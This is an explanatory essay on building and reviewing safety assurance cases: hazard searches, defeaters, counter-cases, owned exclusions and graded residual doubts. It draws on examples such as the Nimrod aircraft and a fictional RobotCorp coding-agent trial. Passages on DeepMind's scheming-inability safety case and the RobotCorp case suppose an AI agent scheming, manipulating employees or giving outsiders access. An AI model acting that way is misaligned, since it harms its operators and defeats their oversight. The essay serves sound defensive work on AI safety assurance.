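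A hazard search can provide evidence about how well people looked, but it can't prove that they found everything. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a well-established method applied with care, but they give no credit for the number of hazards found. Even a method that has a 95% chance of finding each hazard, independently of the others, has only a 13% chance of finding all 40 hazards in a system (0.95^40). A detection rate measured from past searches is probably too high as well, because researchers can count only the missed hazards that later came to light.

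Bloomfield and Rushby concede that an argument based on hazards shows only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". The author should therefore describe the search for hazards in enough detail for reviewers to criticise it, including who took part, which documents they used and why they stopped. For the Nimrod, such a description would have shown that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft were not involved.

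Reviewers can also look for omitted hazards themselves. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers brainstormed routes to severe harm and developed four of them. They distinguished direct causes of harm from changes that weaken a company's defences against a later model. For example, staff might gradually rely too much on AI. This could happen even if the current model had no hidden aims, so testing that model for stealth wouldn't reveal the problem.

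Other lists can help reveal omissions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing the case with a relevant standard and recording each objective the case does not meet as a defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts published doubts into seven broad categories. A search of two decades of papers, plus arguments from the research team, yielded only six safety arguments, because many papers presented part of a case without mentioning any doubts. The categories are useful as prompts, but six arguments are too few to show which doubts are most common.

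### Counter-cases and additional claims

A team can also look for omissions by arguing that the system is unsafe. In their manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this "countercase" to a different team, which may see problems the first team missed. A countercase needs only one strong argument to succeed. For the reactor protection system, the second team might argue that needless shutdowns put too much stress on the plant. The first team would need other evidence to answer this, because no number of successful trip tests could resolve the doubt.

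The manifesto also warns that a completely independent team may raise objections unrelated to the original argument. If that team fails to show that the system is unsafe, this doesn't prove that the system is safe. Establishing safety by refuting every reason why a system might be unsafe would require a complete list of those reasons, which is as hard to obtain as a complete list of hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be more useful to argue for several related top-level claims about the same system. The reactor's operator could limit needless shutdowns as well as failures to trip. Suppose each of the four sensor channels gives two false alarms a year. If any one channel can trip the reactor, there will be about eight needless shutdowns a year. If two channels must agree, there will be almost none, provided the false alarms are brief and independent. The limit on failures to trip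 allows the first design, but a limit of one needless shutdown a year would rule it out.

When Bloomfield and Rushby published the manifesto in 2020, they had not yet evaluated either idea but intended to. The DeepMind reviewers, who included Bloomfield, have since built counter-cases, but they had no second team for comparison.

### Exclusions, expiry and accepted doubts

Some hazards belong in another safety case. The author should then write down what the claim excludes and name someone who has agreed to deal with it. For the insulin pump, the list might include these invented entries:

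| Excluded from the claim | Owner | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Use by children | The maker's head of paediatric trials | Complete a separate safety case before any sale for children |
| Tampering through the phone app | The maker's security manager | Report test results before each release of the app |
| Wrong doses on prescriptions | The hospital's chief pharmacist | Confirm in writing that a second person checks each prescription |

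RobotCorp's trial safety case assigns half of the permitted risk to human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming by the coding agent. It delegates malice and mistakes to separate safety cases, which were outside the scope of the trial. Three-quarters of the permitted risk therefore depends on arguments that the team did not write. A real company would have to name someone responsible for each of those arguments, because the top-level claim has no support until the arguments about malice, mistakes and scheming all exist.

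Harm with mixed causes also needs an owner. The RobotCorp case assigns it to the branch that matches the dominant cause. This prevents double counting, but the team had not tested the rule on such harms, so two owners might still each leave the same harm to the other.

A claim also needs conditions that end its validity, and meeting one of them should restrict the system's use. If RobotCorp changes the model version, the agent's supporting software or its permissions during the three months the claim covers, the agent may only propose changes to the product's code, not add them itself, until the changed system passes the checks again. This is stronger than an expiry date on a document, because people can keep using a system after its paperwork has expired.

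Some changes are harder to detect than a change of version. One doubt about RobotCorp's case is that employees may behave differently as they get used to the agent. The team rated this doubt high and concluded that more evidence or better arguments could not resolve it. The company could still watch for signs that employees' behavior is changing. For example, it could plant faults in the code and suspend the claim if reviewers catch fewer of them than before.

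A company that supplies a component can pass such conditions on to its customers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites the established railway practice of stating "safety application conditions", which tell customers what assumptions the supplier's claim depends on and what they have to do. The paper recommends that AI developers do the same, since a customer who buys a model does not also get the developer's monitoring.

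Some doubts will remain, and someone has to decide whether to accept them. Bloomfield and Rushby sort them into three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the limit for concern | The author must remove or reduce it |
| Minor | One is below the limit, but many together could exceed it | The author must count them and assess their total |
| Negligible | Many similar doubts together stay below the limit | The doubts can remain |

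Suppose the limit is a risk of one in 20,000 and each minor doubt adds one in a million. Ten such doubts add one in 100,000, which is acceptable, but 100 add one in 10,000, which is twice the limit. Reviewers who approved the doubts one at a time would not notice that the total was too high.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for recording each doubt, with fields for the affected claim, the severity, the reviewers' expertise, the events that could trigger the problem and the risks that remain. A company that uses it should also record who accepted those risks and when.

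A recorded doubt can be hidden again once it is accepted. When the software for Assurance 2.0 checks an argument, it treats an accepted doubt as if it were false, so the top-level claim can appear fully supported. If the Nimrod's analysts had entered the fire hazard as a defeater, the claim that the aircraft was safe would have remained unsupported. But the project team could have removed that warning by accepting the hazard, much as it actually rated the hazard "Tolerable".

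The assessor's final statement should list the accepted doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors also state what evidence could disprove their judgement. For the Nimrod, such evidence could have been a fuel leak rate higher than assumed.

### Is a simplification "true enough"?

An unquestioned simplification can leave a hazard out of an argument. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield proposes identifying each simplification and asking whether it is "true enough" for the decision. For example, the calculation of the driverless shuttle's stopping distance treated the road as level. With the same braking force, the shuttle would need about 18 metres to stop on a 5% downhill slope and about 25 metres on a 10% slope. Its sensors must detect a child at least 20 metres away, so the simplification is true enough for the 5% slope but not for the 10% slope.

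Bloomfield also proposes comparing the case with outside knowledge, such as other safety cases and research in related fields. The case's author has to explain any differences. This guards against an argument that is consistent only because its author left out awkward facts. The guidance for the RobotCorp trial includes a good question for detecting this: "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?"

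Four people ran the trial over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. Some played experts who built the argument, while others played the decision-maker. They examined four simplifications, and none proved true enough. The team recorded three as defeaters because they lacked sufficient evidence, and had already replaced the fourth.

These results are weaker than they seem. All four simplifications came from the part of the argument that the team had adopted from Google DeepMind and planned to delete. DeepMind and the external reviewers had already raised doubts about at least one of the three. The trial showed that people can apply the test, but it provided little evidence that the test finds problems other methods miss.

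Comparing the case with outside knowledge was more productive. The team read British guidance on the risk from human insiders and noticed that RobotCorp's case ignored several hazards. The agent might manipulate employees, teach a malicious employee new skills, or give an outsider access to the company's systems. The guidance also led the team to question whether it had been right to leave misuse to another safety case. This question did not come up in the team's own check for whether the case had been made coherent by leaving things out, which had the result "None identified".

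The trial also led the team to conclude that it could not justify deploying the agent and to consider instead whether RobotCorp should pay for further controls and evidence. The team regards this change as a benefit of the whole method, but a conventional hazard analysis might have had the same effect.

Much remained untested. The company was fictional, so nobody could check whether the team had missed any real hazards. The team had no evidence on whether the proposed controls worked, and did not assess residual risk or overall confidence. It devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case, but did not give them to anyone. No other team worked on the same case without the method for comparison. The team also applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI, but only in outline.

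### How well do reviewers find flaws?

All these remedies rely on reviewers noticing what is missing, which is difficult. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) points out that reviewers may still have to extract the argument from the documents, and that authors may assume reviewers know the system as well as its developers do.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All relied on some form of review. Only five described reviews in which someone checked whether each step in the argument followed, although others may have done this without mentioning it. One participant thought people trusted peer review more than they should.

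Twelve participants had used defeaters. One said that when their organisation first used them, it found about 25 problems that it had overlooked in safety cases for earlier releases, and that about half were hard to fix. This is the most encouraging result for any of the new remedies, but it is one person's recollection, and a fresh review by another method might have found just as many problems. Participants complained that they had no clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters.

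AI systems can produce many doubts, called defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Human reviewers scored the parts of each defeater from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific and reasonable). Such scores can help a team discard useless doubts, but not find flaws that both the AI and the reviewers missed.

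The evidence for these remedies is uneven. HAZOP has a long record of industrial use, and practitioners report that defeaters helped them. Counter-cases and the "true enough" test have had small trials in which their developers took part. The advice to use several top-level claims, name an owner for each exclusion and grade residual doubts rests mainly on professional judgement. It is still sensible, since naming an owner takes little effort and an exclusion that nobody owns is an obvious danger.

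Researchers could test reviewers by planting flaws in a safety case. *Understanding* suggests showing reviewers plausible but faulty output from automated tools. It also cites research that people often think they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. RobotCorp's case includes a plan for a similar experiment with code. One group of reviewers would see the agent's explanation of each change and another would not, and the company would compare how many faults each group caught. For safety arguments, one group could use defeaters while the other does an ordinary review.

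The experiment should include deleted hazards as well as false statements, because omissions are probably harder to notice. It should also record which flaws each reviewer misses. Two reviewers who each find 60% of the flaws will together find 84% if their misses are independent, but only 60% if they miss the same ones. The researchers could still test only the kinds of omission they had thought of.
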